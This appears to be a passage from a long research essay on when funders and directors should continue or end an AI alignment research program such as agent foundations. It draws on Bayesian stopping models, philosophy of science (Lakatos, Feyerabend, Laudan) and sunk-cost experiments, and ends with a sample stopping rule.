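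The growth of mathematics makes the data harder to interpret. Hisano and Sornette used world population, which grew by nearly 2% a year over the period, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If every researcher-year had the same chance of settling a conjecture, the yearly rate should have risen as the profession grew. A steady rate fits better with Davidson's assumption about AI research that each 1% increase in total effort has the same chance of success, because a field growing at a constant pace has the same number of such increases each year. But Hisano and Sornette warn that the growth largely hides the true distribution, and that they have too little data to favor one model over another.

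Davidson considered conjectures the least informative of four comparisons for the development of AGI. They are also an imperfect comparison for agent foundations, because a conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians can prove or refute, whereas much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right statement.

Past waiting times can also mislead when the kind of effort changes. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude. In Alpöge's timeline, the main advances came between October 6 and November 16. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as late as July, and around 2035 just before the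 announcement. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, but very few people expected a proof in 2026.

The same tools do not solve every hard problem immediately. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen by Bloom, that he considered both difficult and important. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best model solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. The models might do much better with larger budgets and human guidance.

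An alignment program that adopts such tools should re-estimate λ, because earlier failures are mostly evidence about people working without them. If the tools let a team try in three months what once took ten years, three months of failure with them should lower p about as much as ten years of failure did before.

### Partial results

A program that has not reached its goal has usually produced partial results, such as theorems, definitions or a solved special case. A partial result should raise p only if a workable program is more likely to produce it than an unworkable one. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, so a theorem's difficulty or beauty matters only if it affects that ratio. Suppose p has fallen to 8.4% and the team proves a theorem. If 60% of workable programs and 50% of unworkable ones would have produced a theorem like it by now, p rises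 only to 10%. If the figures are 30% and 3%, p rises to 48%.

Progress on the easy parts of a problem is almost no evidence about whether the whole problem can be solved. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single sub-question may carry almost all of the difficulty, so answering the others barely helps. Mathematicians have settled two of the three parts of Erdős problem 12, but it still counts as open, and we can't infer that it is two-thirds solved. A result on the part that experts consider hardest is far better evidence, especially if they identified that part before the result.

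A solved special case should raise p if its method does not depend on what makes the case special. The Riemann hypothesis is an example. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue in which polynomials replace whole numbers, and Sergei Stepanov later found a new argument for it. His argument relied on multiplicity, a kind of repeated root that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge's proof builds on Stepanov's argument and supplies a substitute for multiplicity. Before that substitute existed, the solved analogue was weaker evidence that a proof of the original hypothesis was near.

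It would be good evidence for agent foundations if someone outside the program used one of its theorems to predict a trained AI system's behavior better than simpler methods did. An unworkable program would seldom produce such a theorem. Logical induction is harder to interpret. It solved a problem that had resisted earlier attempts, but able mathematicians might well have found it even if agent foundations can never help anyone align an AI system. It is better evidence of the team's skill than of the program's workability, so it should raise λ more than p. A higher λ makes later years without success count more heavily against the program, because failure by a skilled team is stronger evidence that the approach is bad or the problem is intractable.

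More papers, more staff, new terminology and longer lists of open questions mostly show activity. If they took a great deal of work and did not reduce the central difficulty, they are even a bad sign, because they add to the effort spent without success.

A lack of partial results can also be evidence that a program is unworkable. Suppose a workable program would reach some milestone at a rate of 0.3 a year and an unworkable one never would. Five years without the milestone would then lower p from 20% to 5%. If λ is 0.1, five years without the final breakthrough would lower it only to 13%. The milestone has to be one that an unworkable program would struggle to reach. If unworkable programs reached it at a rate of 0.1 a year, five years without it would lower p only to 8%.

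### Breakthroughs that look like stagnation

The reader who mentioned the ether also argued that conceptual progress is often invisible until it is complete, and that until then most people see only someone "doing some weird thing over there". The reader's examples were Newton, Darwin and Einstein, who published special relativity and other major work in a single year. On this view, a field that looks stuck may be close to a great advance, and MIRI was too quick to conclude that alignment research would not succeed in time.

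The suddenness of breakthroughs is a fair reason not to lower p much when intermediate results are missing. But the update formula already accounts for it, since a workable program in the formula shows no sign of progress until it succeeds, and p still falls with each year that passes without a solution. To keep p high, a supporter has to argue that breakthroughs are also rare, and if they are rare, another year of work is worth less.

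The examples also come from a list of successes. If 90% of great theories followed a long period in which outsiders saw no progress, but 99% of failed theories went through one too, then such a period is slightly more typical of failure. Historians write far more about Darwin than about people who spent twenty years on a strange idea that turned out to be wrong. Tao found a similar bias in reports of AI solving open problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes his summary: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

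The years before the famous breakthroughs were also more productive than they may have looked from a distance. By 1905 experiments had repeatedly failed to detect the ether, so physicists could see that the existing theory was in trouble, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had many of the key ideas of special relativity. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, but he had set out the theory in a long essay in 1844, and by 1847 his friend Joseph Hooker had read it and could criticize the argument. If an alignment program is heading for a breakthrough that outsiders can't yet see, it should usually be able to show comparable signs of progress to a few well-informed colleagues.

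The greatest danger is that supporters can use the argument to excuse any delay, since it applies as well to fifty years without a result as to five. One way to test a supporter's view is to ask how long a workable program would take to reach an even chance of success. Seven years implies a λ of about 0.1, and 35 years implies about 0.02.

A supporter's estimate of how much longer success will take may reasonably change as time passes. By Sevilla and Erdil's formula, the chance of success is even within the next ten years after ten years of failure, and within the next twenty after twenty. The chance of success in the coming year falls from 9% to 5%. A supporter who gives an even chance within "ten more years" both times is too optimistic the second time, when the formula gives one chance in three, unless she can point to something that has improved the odds. If no length of time without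 success would lower her estimate of p, she is treating λ as close to zero, which makes another year of the program worth almost nothing.

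## Dropping one approach or the whole problem

Ten years without success may mean that a team chose a bad approach or that its problem is hard. If the approach is bad, the team should try another, but if the problem is hard, a new approach will probably stall too, and the team has to decide whether to persist or leave the problem altogether. The stopping model can't distinguish these cases because it treats the program as a single thing.

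### New approaches and old ones

Wu's model separates the two explanations. A researcher starts with no idea how to solve a problem. She can come up with an approach at a fixed cost, but she can't see whether the approach is valid or flawed, or whether the problem is easy or hard. Only work on a valid approach can produce a solution, and it does so at a constant average rate that is higher if the problem is easy. She can divide her effort among her approaches, and she prefers an early solution to a late one.

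If a researcher knows how hard the problem is, she learns nothing about the other approaches when one fails. Her best policy is to give each approach the same amount of work, then drop it for good and start the next. She should give each one more time if new approaches take a lot of resources to start, and less time if a valid approach would succeed quickly.

If a team doesn't know how hard a problem is, each failure also changes its view of every other approach. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and any approach has a 50% chance of being valid. Five years of work on a valid approach has a 90% chance of solving an easy problem and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. Success is worth 100 units, and starting a new approach costs 9 units. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the team reviews its work every five years and looks only five years ahead, unlike Wu's researcher,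 who considers the whole future.

| Work so far, without success | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that A is valid | Chance of success in five more years on existing approaches | Chance of success in five years on a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years on A | 63% | 33% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| 5 years each on A and B | 75% | 38% | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| 7.5 years each on A and B | 76% | 36% | 4.5% | 14.5% |

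At the first review, starting approach B is worth 19.7 − 9, or 10.7 units, compared with 6.0 for staying with A, so the team starts B. At the second, a third approach would be worth 6.0 units, so the team does better to return to A and split its time between A and B, which is worth 6.6. At the third review, the new approach is again worth more, at 5.5 units compared with 4.5.

B's failure suggests that A failed only because the problem is hard, which makes A more likely to be valid. Even so, the chance that five more years on A alone would succeed falls slightly, from 6.0% to 5.6%. The team goes back to its old approaches because a new one's chance of success has fallen much further. If the team had known that the problem was easy, it would never have gone back, because a new approach would always have had a 45% chance of success and one it had already tried about 8%.

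Wu proves that the best policy always has the researcher work on her first approach up to a limit, then on a second until it has had as much work as the first, then on both equally up to a higher limit, and only then pay for a third. The limit rises each time, so she always returns to the existing approaches before adding another. This return can be short. In one of Wu's examples, where a hard problem only halves the success rate, the first two approaches get 1.06 units of time each and the return lasts 0.13 units.

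The researcher stops looking for new approaches only if a hard problem can't be solved at all. If a hard problem can be solved, even slowly, then after enough failure she concludes that all her present approaches are flawed, since a valid one would have worked by then. The failure of flawed approaches isn't evidence that the problem is hard, so she becomes nearly as hopeful about it as she was at the start.

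If a hard problem may be impossible, the search for a solution eventually ends. In the example, the odds that the problem is solvable start at even and halve with each approach the team exhausts, reaching 1 to 4 after two and 1 to 8 after three. A third approach would therefore have a 10% chance of ever working, and a fourth a 5.6% chance. At 9 units each, a patient team should try the third but not the fourth.

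### Where alignment differs from the model

In Wu's model, researchers lose nothing by working, so one who has stopped looking for new approaches keeps working on the old ones forever. An alignment team has other things to do. Suppose its members could produce 8 units in five years by working elsewhere. In the example, they should still try A and then B. After B fails, returning to the old approaches is worth 6.6 units and starting a third is worth 6.0, so they should leave the problem. A team should drop the whole problem when its best remaining option, new or old, is worth less than what its members could produce elsewhere.

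Wu also treats approaches as succeeding or failing independently, although Wu notes that the results survive some correlation. Work on logical uncertainty, embedded agents and decision theory all assumes that a theory of idealized agents will apply to the systems that developers train, so failures in these three areas should count as closer to one failure than to three. MIRI's 2017 program was closer to a second approach, though the same organization chose both.

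Wu's researcher can pick up an old approach exactly where she left it, but a real team may have disbanded by then. This is a reason to work somewhat longer on an approach before dropping it, or to leave one or two people on it.

The model also differs from real research in several less important ways. Real approaches are not equally promising, and Wu expects a researcher to start with the ones most likely to work. As the researcher's remaining ideas get worse, she has a reason to revisit old approaches even if she knows how hard the problem is. She may also return to them because of a deadline, as in Carnehl and Schneider's model. If a funder takes part of the reward and she alone bears the cost of new approaches, she tries too few of them. Success in the model is unmistakable, whereas an alignment method could seem to work and later fail in a more capable system.

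### Progressive and degenerating programs

The model needs probabilities that nobody can measure. Some philosophers of science have looked instead for signs in the work itself that a program has gone wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed the best-known ones in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). He described a research program as a series of theories that share a hard core of claims. When a prediction fails, the program's supporters keep the core and change the assumptions around it. He called a program progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if they lead to no new predictions or only to false ones.

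Lakatos's example of a program that went through both phases is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. In 1913 it predicted series of hydrogen spectral lines that nobody had observed, and experimenters found them in 1914, 1922 and 1924. But the program later fell behind the experiments. When its formula for the spectra of certain molecules turned out to be wrong, physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the data but had no justification in the theory. Wave mechanics soon replaced Bohr's program.

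Lakatos held that the objective reason to reject a research program was a rival that explained its successes and predicted more, and that a degenerating phase alone was not sufficient. He also wanted scientists to shelter young programs from powerful rivals, because these programs might need decades of theoretical work before making their first new prediction. The kinetic theory of heat, for instance, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before work on Brownian motion put it ahead in 1905.

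Agent foundations makes few predictions about experiments, so this test hardly applies to it. A related idea of Lakatos's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes, suits it better. Lakatos used it to criticize Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of inductive reasoning. Carnap began by asking how evidence can partly confirm a scientific theory. This raised sub-problems, which raised more sub-problems, and because Carnap solved some of them, the program looked active. It ended in technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. In Lakatos's view, a shift to a more important problem is not a fault, but a shift is degenerating if the new problems are less interesting than the original one. In extreme cases, researchers work only on problems that the program itself created.

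The five-and-ten problem is vulnerable to this criticism. It arises for agents that act on proofs about their own actions, and developers don't build AI systems that way. A defender can reply that any system that reasons about its own choices has to consider what would happen if it took actions it won't in fact take. Logical induction is less vulnerable, since mathematicians were judging the odds of unproved claims long before anyone worried about AI. A director could apply the test by counting the steps between each open problem and a question about a real AI system, and checking whether that number has grown. This would show which parts of the program have drifted, but not whether the program's original aim is achievable.

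Even Lakatos could badly misjudge a research program. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's collaboration, argued that the program that explained group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the one that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that IQ scores had risen far above those of earlier generations in the same populations. Heredity could not explain this rise, and the program Urbach had called degenerating became the more successful one.

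### Why not wait a little longer?

Paul Feyerabend objected in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume that these standards have no practical force without a time limit. A program that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. But whatever the limit, one can ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos replied that he was appraising programs, not telling scientists or grantmakers what to do. He allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating program as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought a standard that forbids nothing is barely a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still considers his dilemma an open problem for Lakatos's theory.

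Feyerabend's objection is strong against a single rule for all of science, but a funder can answer his question by stopping when p falls to the threshold. The resulting time limit applies to one program. It rests on uncertain estimates and will sometimes end a program that was about to recover, but it is not arbitrary, because it changes with the program's prospects and the alternatives.

Agent foundations also has a deadline. Physicists could wait decades for evidence that the kinetic theory of heat was right. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, giving agent foundations the decades of protection that Lakatos recommended for research programs would mean finishing too late.

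### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to find out what it can do. A researcher who gives agent foundations a 5% chance of success can therefore pursue it without inconsistency. A funder can also accept every theorem the field has proved and still decline to pay for more, so praise for MIRI's mathematics does not settle whether anyone should continue it.

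According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan also proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals. A tradition progresses when its theories become more effective at solving problems. This rule has an advantage over Lakatos's test of new predictions because Laudan counted conceptual problems as well as empirical ones. By this measure, agent foundations probably looked most attractive around 2016, when logical induction appeared.

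*In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978) notes that Laudan needs to count and weigh solved problems. This is difficult for alignment programs. Someone comparing them would have to decide how many modest results about trained systems equal one result like logical induction, and people who disagree about agent foundations will disagree about that too. The rule also leaves out how valuable success would be. A long shot may solve nothing for years and still be worth more than a rival that solves a small problem every month. Von Eckardt also criticizes the rule, with special attention to whether cognitive science is worth pursuing.

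Later philosophers have suggested other criteria. Those in *Rationally warranted promise* include an idea's empirical fertility, conceptual viability and potential coherence. Agent foundations would do poorly on the first and better on the other two, so a decision-maker would still have to decide which matters most, based on what the research is for.

### Four questions in order

Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, propose that a judgment about whether research is worth pursuing has three parts: who would pursue it, what they would pursue, and which goals it would serve. Many arguments about ending a program fail to separate these parts. Considering the goal first and the people last helps avoid replacing a team whose goal no longer matters.

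1. Is the goal still needed? If not, end the program.
2. Is the formal framing wrong? If so, restate the problem before doing more work on it.
3. Is the method wrong? If so, keep the problem and change how people work on it.
4. Is the team wrong? If so, find other people or another host.

A goal can stop being worth pursuing because somebody else has reached it or because a result would now come too late. Agent foundations research has at least two goals, to understand agency and to help align the first very powerful AI systems. If there is too little time for it to help with alignment, the goal of understanding agency may still justify a place in a university mathematics department, but it can't justify spending money that a donor gave to prevent a catastrophe.

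A team can test its framing by imagining that someone solves its main open problem tomorrow and asking what an AI developer would do differently. If nobody has a plausible answer, more theorems are unlikely to help. Logical induction came close to a real test of this kind, since developers could not use the result. That might mean the framing was wrong, or only that several stages of work remained. Researchers who think stages remain should be able to name the next one.

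A research program can continue after one of its framings proves wrong. Researchers in agent foundations have already moved on from AIXI's picture of an agent outside its world and from the theory of uncertainty that Gödel's theorem ruled out. A director should become more worried if each new framing is further from real systems than the last.

A team can judge its method more easily when the problem is precise. If it has failed to prove a clearly stated conjecture, it can give the conjecture to the AI systems that have recently proved much harder ones. A quick proof would show that the old method caused the failure, and a long failure would suggest that the problem is hard. This works less well for agent foundations, where much of the task is to find the right statement. A team in that field might change its method by studying trained systems for a year and using their behavior to choose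 among definitions.

The team is the most tempting thing to blame because its members are more visible than the difficulty of the problem. The best evidence that the team is at fault would be another group succeeding on the same problem with the same method, but such comparisons are rare because few people work on agent foundations. A funder could arrange one by paying two or three outsiders to spend six months on a problem the team considers important. If they get no further, the team is probably not the main obstacle, although six months is too short to show much about a problem that might take ten years.

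If the goal still matters and the framing, method and team all seem sound, the most likely remaining explanation for the lack of progress is that the problem is hard. The program should then lower its estimate of λ and compare another year of work with the best alternative. Leaving the problem may be right even if the program has framed it well and studied it competently.

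## Sunk costs, and the opposite error of quitting early

A team can understand why it is stuck and still choose badly, because its members hate to abandon what they have put into the program. A sunk cost is money, time or reputation already spent that can't be recovered. The sunk-cost error is to treat that spending as a reason in itself to continue.

Suppose two programs have the same p, λ, V and c, but one has spent $20 million and the other $1 million. A funder who prefers the first because it has spent more is making the sunk-cost error. She isn't making it if she thinks the money trained a better team, since the programs then differ in λ. She also isn't making it if she marks the first program down for spending $20 million without success, since they then differ in p. Past spending can change any of these estimates, but once she has updated them she should ignore it.

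In 1981 a US senator openly made the sunk-cost error, arguing that stopping the costly Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer (1985) quoted the speech in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* and ran ten experiments to see how common such reasoning is.

### Experiments on money already spent

The most famous of the ten experiments took place at a university theater. The first 60 people to buy season tickets were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15, $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer left out six who had bought as couples. Once everyone had paid, the price should not have affected how often they went. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

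This evidence is weak. The differences were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in the predicted direction, and would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, although it left buyers with a much smaller sunk cost.

Arkes and Blumer found larger effects when they asked students about imaginary investments. In one scenario, an airline company has completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect when a competitor starts selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last $1 million to finish. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed building such a plane for $1 million, only 10 of 60 students agreed. But the $1 million buys a $10 million plane in the first case and only a $1 million plane in the second.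 In another version, the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed, but that is ten times the cost of finishing the plane in the first scenario. Some of the gap may therefore come from students sensibly reasoning that a nearly finished project is cheap to complete.

Past spending also seems to make people more optimistic. Students who read that the company had already invested in the plane put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who read that it had not. Optimism explains at most part of the sunk cost effect, because Arkes and Hutzel still found the effect in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect* when they told people the exact chance of success.

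Learning about sunk costs made little difference to students' answers to another of Arkes and Blumer's questions. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students whose economics course had just covered sunk costs, 20 chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 students who had never studied economics.

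According to Jackson and colleagues (2018), a 2012 review of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that people who have already spent money and time on a failing course of action are more likely to increase their commitment to it. Pooled experiments on money show an average effect of about half a standard deviation, though most of them use hypothetical choices. The evidence on effort is less consistent. FORRT's *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three failed attempts to reproduce one such effect. This inconsistency matters for alignment, where the largest sunk cost is often years of someone's work.

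### Responsibility for the first decision

People can also escalate their commitment to a choice because they made it themselves. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another officer had chosen. All then saw how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between them. Students gave the previously chosen division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw proposed that people invest more to justify their past decisions.

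In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people. The table shows the average amount of the $20 million that went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

| | Participant made the first choice | Another officer made it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
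| Division did badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

The effect of responsibility held up, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect of failure reversed, since people gave less to a division that had done badly, regardless of who had chosen it. The effect of responsibility may not be pure self-justification, because someone who picks a division presumably had reasons to expect it to do well, and may still find them convincing after five bad years.

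Other attempts found no escalation. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, but their participants either cut the failing division's share or split the money about evenly. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects.

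A research director should therefore expect a program's founder to fund it somewhat more generously than a successor would. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that bad news will make the founder spend more.

### When past spending is a good reason to continue

Some behavior that looks like the sunk-cost error is sensible. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people can rationally respond to past spending because of the information it provides, its effect on their reputations, or limits on their money and time.

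Time limits are easy to overlook. If a researcher has four years before the deadline and needs two to retrain, changing fields would take half of her remaining time. She may therefore be right to stay with a program she would not choose if she were starting her career. The skills she has gained also make her more productive in this program than a beginner would be.

A funder also benefits from a reputation for finishing what it starts. If it drops programs at the first disappointment, good researchers will hesitate to begin a ten-year project with its money. Protecting that reputation is a future benefit of continuing, so it belongs in the calculation, but the benefit is limited. A director who appeals to it should be able to say who would think less of the organization for stopping and what it would lose as a result. The same people might respect the organization more for honestly closing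 a hopeless program.

The philosopher Ryan Doody argues that people can reasonably want their lives to make sense to others without revealing that their efforts were wasted, partly because others use this to judge whether they would make good teammates. Thomas Kelly, also a philosopher, has defended the related idea that a person may reasonably want past sacrifices not to have been in vain. These may be good reasons for a researcher to finish her own work, but they give a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe little reason to fund it.

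Sticking with a choice can also make sense when someone cannot rank her options. Research by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, as described by the business school IESE, suggests that people with incomplete preferences have good reason to keep to a choice because this makes their behavior consistent. A researcher who can't say whether agent foundations or interpretability (the study of how trained models work inside) is the better use of her career will probably achieve more by staying in either than by switching every year. This reason no longer applies once she can see that one field is better.

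### A search that never ends

Failure can be a reason to continue. After Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes malaria, researchers had to find out how it spread. Benkert and Letina (2025) use this problem as an example in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*. A researcher who finds no parasite in the soil should worry that her methods can't detect it anywhere. But if her methods work and the parasite is in only one place, the places she hasn't checked are now more likely to contain it.

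Suppose there are ten possible places, and a 50% chance that she would find the parasite in one of them. Each place then has a 5% chance. After five failures, the chance that she will find it in one of the other five has fallen to 33%, but the chance for each of them has risen to 6.7%. If she fails in nine, the last has a 9.1% chance.

In Benkert and Letina's model, a researcher faces a continuous range of projects, at most one of which would succeed. She starts with the cheapest, and the cost of the others rises without limit. If the initial chance that any project would succeed is p, and she has tested a share s of them without success, each remaining project is 1/(1 − sp) times as likely to succeed as it was at the start.

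They prove that if a search is worth starting, stopping before it succeeds is never right. Suppose a searcher planned to stop after a certain year. In that year she would test every project worth its cost, and the last one she tested would only just break even. If they all failed, the projects just beyond it would become more likely to succeed while costing almost the same, so they would now be worth testing.

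The search does shrink, however. Let p be 50%, let success be worth 100 units, and let testing another small slice of the projects cost 10/(1 − s) times the size of the slice. A researcher who looks only one year ahead would behave as follows.

| Year | Share of projects tested | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16 units |
| 2 | 8% | 5 units |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.7 units |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.07 units |

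Although she never stops, she gets through at most 89% of the projects. By the third year, her expected gain after costs is only about 0.02 units, so even a small fixed cost, such as rent, would justify stopping.

Some researchers have suggested setting an "alarm clock" to end searches that go on too long. Benkert and Letina reply that an outsider who ignores what the researcher has learned from her failures may mistake a sensible search for stubbornness and end it too soon.

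Agent foundations fits their model poorly. Nobody has a list of candidate theories of agency that is known to contain at most one right answer, and no test permanently rules out a theory. In the earlier example based on Wu's model, the failure of two approaches did not change the probability that a third was valid, but it suggested that the problem was hard, which made the third less promising.

The model's researcher never repeats a failed project, and she eventually cuts her spending. Outsiders can check whether a real team does the same. A team that has stayed the same size for ten years and is still working on its first idea can't use this result to defend itself.

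### What keeps alignment researchers in place

A mathematician who has spent ten years on agent foundations may be among the best in the world at it and a beginner in other fields. That is a reason to stay, since her alternatives are worth less, but it is easy to exaggerate because she knows what she would lose by leaving and can only guess how good she would be at something else after two years of practice. Her salary may also depend on the program, which gives her a financial interest in its survival.

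Her work may be part of her identity too. If she has told everyone for years that her problem is central to human survival, leaving it can feel like admitting those years were a mistake. One of Arkes and Blumer's experiments suggests how this could distort her scientific judgment. Students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. If the company had just bought new delivery trucks, 49 of 64 would buy the press. If it had just bought a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 would, even though the bargain would improve their printing by the same proportion. A team might similarly reject a better theory because adopting it would make their own look like a waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three other studies of how people avoid waste and replicated two.

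People's choices can also be affected by what others have already invested. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports this result from eight experiments with 6,076 people. A junior researcher may therefore continue a program out of respect for the founder who gave it twenty years, and replacing the founder with a loyal deputy may not remove the pressure to continue.

The belief that no other plan exists is harder to answer, because someone can hold it without being influenced by sunk costs. It often combines the claim that nothing else would solve the whole problem with the claim that nothing else is worth doing. The first can be true even if the second is false. If another year of theory would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and a year of work on containing misaligned systems would lower it by 0.03 percentage points, containment is the better use of the year,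 even if it could never solve the whole problem.

### Pressures to quit early

Past spending can also push people to stop. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated a question in which people imagine losing either $10 or a ticket they have already bought. Of those who imagined losing the money, 90% would buy a ticket, compared with 77% of those who imagined losing the ticket. Both groups face the same choice, but those who lost the ticket seem to feel that they have already paid once. A funder who says "we have spent enough on this" may be making the same mistake.

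Funders' impatience can do even more damage. If λ is 0.1, a funder who ends every program that has produced no breakthrough in its first two years will end 82% of the workable ones, even though two years without a breakthrough should lower p only from 20% to 17%. Researchers who know this will turn to problems that produce something publishable in two years, and the program may continue in name while its members stop working on the hard part.

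Fashion is a partly legitimate reason to leave a field, since a productive new research area raises c. But researchers can easily overcount colleagues' departures as evidence. If ten people leave a field and nine of them leave because the first did, a researcher who stays has learned only one person's opinion. She may also be more valuable than before, since a field with two researchers loses more from one departure than a field with twelve.

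Despair is a worse guide, because it usually applies to every approach at once. Suppose a researcher becomes convinced that every approach to alignment is ten times less likely to work than she had thought. The values of her own program and her best alternative within alignment both fall tenfold, so her choice between them should not change. A shorter deadline could change that choice, because it hurts multi-stage theory more than work that produces results sooner. She may have good reason to leave for the sake of her health, but that is a poor reason to close the program.

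People who have made one of these errors may be more likely to make the other next. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) asked 126 managers whether to launch an airbag sensor that was expected to miss all its targets. Some read that they had previously backed a brake sensor that failed. The others read that they had blocked one and then seen a competitor succeed with something similar. Those told they had blocked a success were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was small, and there was no comparison group without an earlier mistake, so the difference could come from either group's reaction to its past mistake. Still, a funder who regrets missing one long shot should be careful with the next.

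### Telling the two errors apart

The best-known test for sunk-cost thinking is to ask whether a newcomer with the same knowledge would start the program today. This removes pride and loyalty from the decision, but it can remove good reasons to continue too. Suppose that V is 1,000 and p is 4%. An experienced team has a λ of 0.15 and a c of only 3, because its skills are so specialized. A new team would have a λ of 0.05 and a c of 5. Another year is worth 6 units for the experienced team, twice its opportunity cost, and 2 units for the new team, less than half of its own. The experienced team should therefore continue, even though no newcomer should start the program.

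A fairer version of the test gives the imaginary newcomer the team's skills, unfinished work and job prospects, but not its history. This version can still mislead if she also inherits the team's estimates, because past spending may have inflated them. She should instead start from the record of what the team tried and what happened.

A director can also bring in a real newcomer. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a functioning organization and found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker handle later decisions. But an outsider may not know what the team has learned from its failures, a risk that Benkert and Letina describe. She may also have her own favorites or follow the fashion more closely than the team does. Making the original decision-maker justify herself is a doubtful substitute, because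 FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed replication of the finding that accountability reduces escalation.

A director who wants to stop can check for the opposite error by asking which estimate has changed since she last thought the program worth continuing. If p, λ, V, c and the deadline all look the same and only her mood or the field's interests have changed, she is probably quitting too early. But each year without success lowers p a little, so a program can cross the threshold in a year much like the one before. She should therefore compare her current estimates with those she made at the start as well as with last year's.

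Another test is for the researcher to imagine that agent foundations is the popular, prestigious field and her best alternative is the obscure one. If she would then make the opposite choice, status is probably affecting her judgment, though the test doesn't show which choice is right. The test also leaves out a real advantage of popular fields, which attract collaborators and money that make each member more productive.

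All these tests rely on the judgment of people who already want a particular answer. A director who passes the newcomer test, for example, may have imagined a newcomer who agrees with her. This bias is one reason to write down the conditions for stopping before anyone has much to lose.

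## Setting the conditions for stopping in advance

A director can protect herself from some of this bias by writing a stopping rule while the program is new. The rule in the earlier example, to shrink a team unless an outsider uses one of its results on a trained AI system by the end of 2028, is weak because a friend of the team could meet the condition in an afternoon. Also, nobody is assigned to judge borderline cases, and nobody has estimated how often a workable program would fail to meet the condition.

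### Writing the rule

A director or funder can write a stronger rule in six steps:

1. State what success would change. Name the people who would use the result, what they would do differently, and the last date on which it would still help them. If nobody can do this, the later steps have nothing to measure.
2. Write down p and λ, along with V and c. Several people should do this separately before comparing answers. They should then work out what their estimates predict. If p is 10% and λ is 0.1, three years without a breakthrough lower p only to 7.6%, so a review after three years needs other evidence.
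3. Name observations that would lower p. Beside each one, write how likely a workable program and an unworkable one would be to avoid it. Some of these observations should be about the outside world, such as developers abandoning the kind of system that the theory describes.
4. Give every condition a review date and a budget. The money should run out soon after the review, so that continuing takes a decision and stopping does not.
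5. Decide who judges. The judges should not depend on the program for their salaries, and at least one should have had no part in starting it. At least one should also know the field well enough to recognize a trivial result.
6. Say what follows each verdict, including an unclear one. Otherwise "unclear" will usually mean that the program continues.

A rule for an eight-person theory team that starts in January 2027 might look like this:

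| Date | Condition | If the team meets it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Three outside researchers apply the team's definition of an agent to the same 20 cases and agree on at least 16 | Keep eight people | Restate the problem and hire nobody |
| End of 2028 | An outside group that the funder chose uses one of the team's theorems to predict a trained system's behavior better than a simpler method does | Keep eight people and consider adding more | Cut the team to two |
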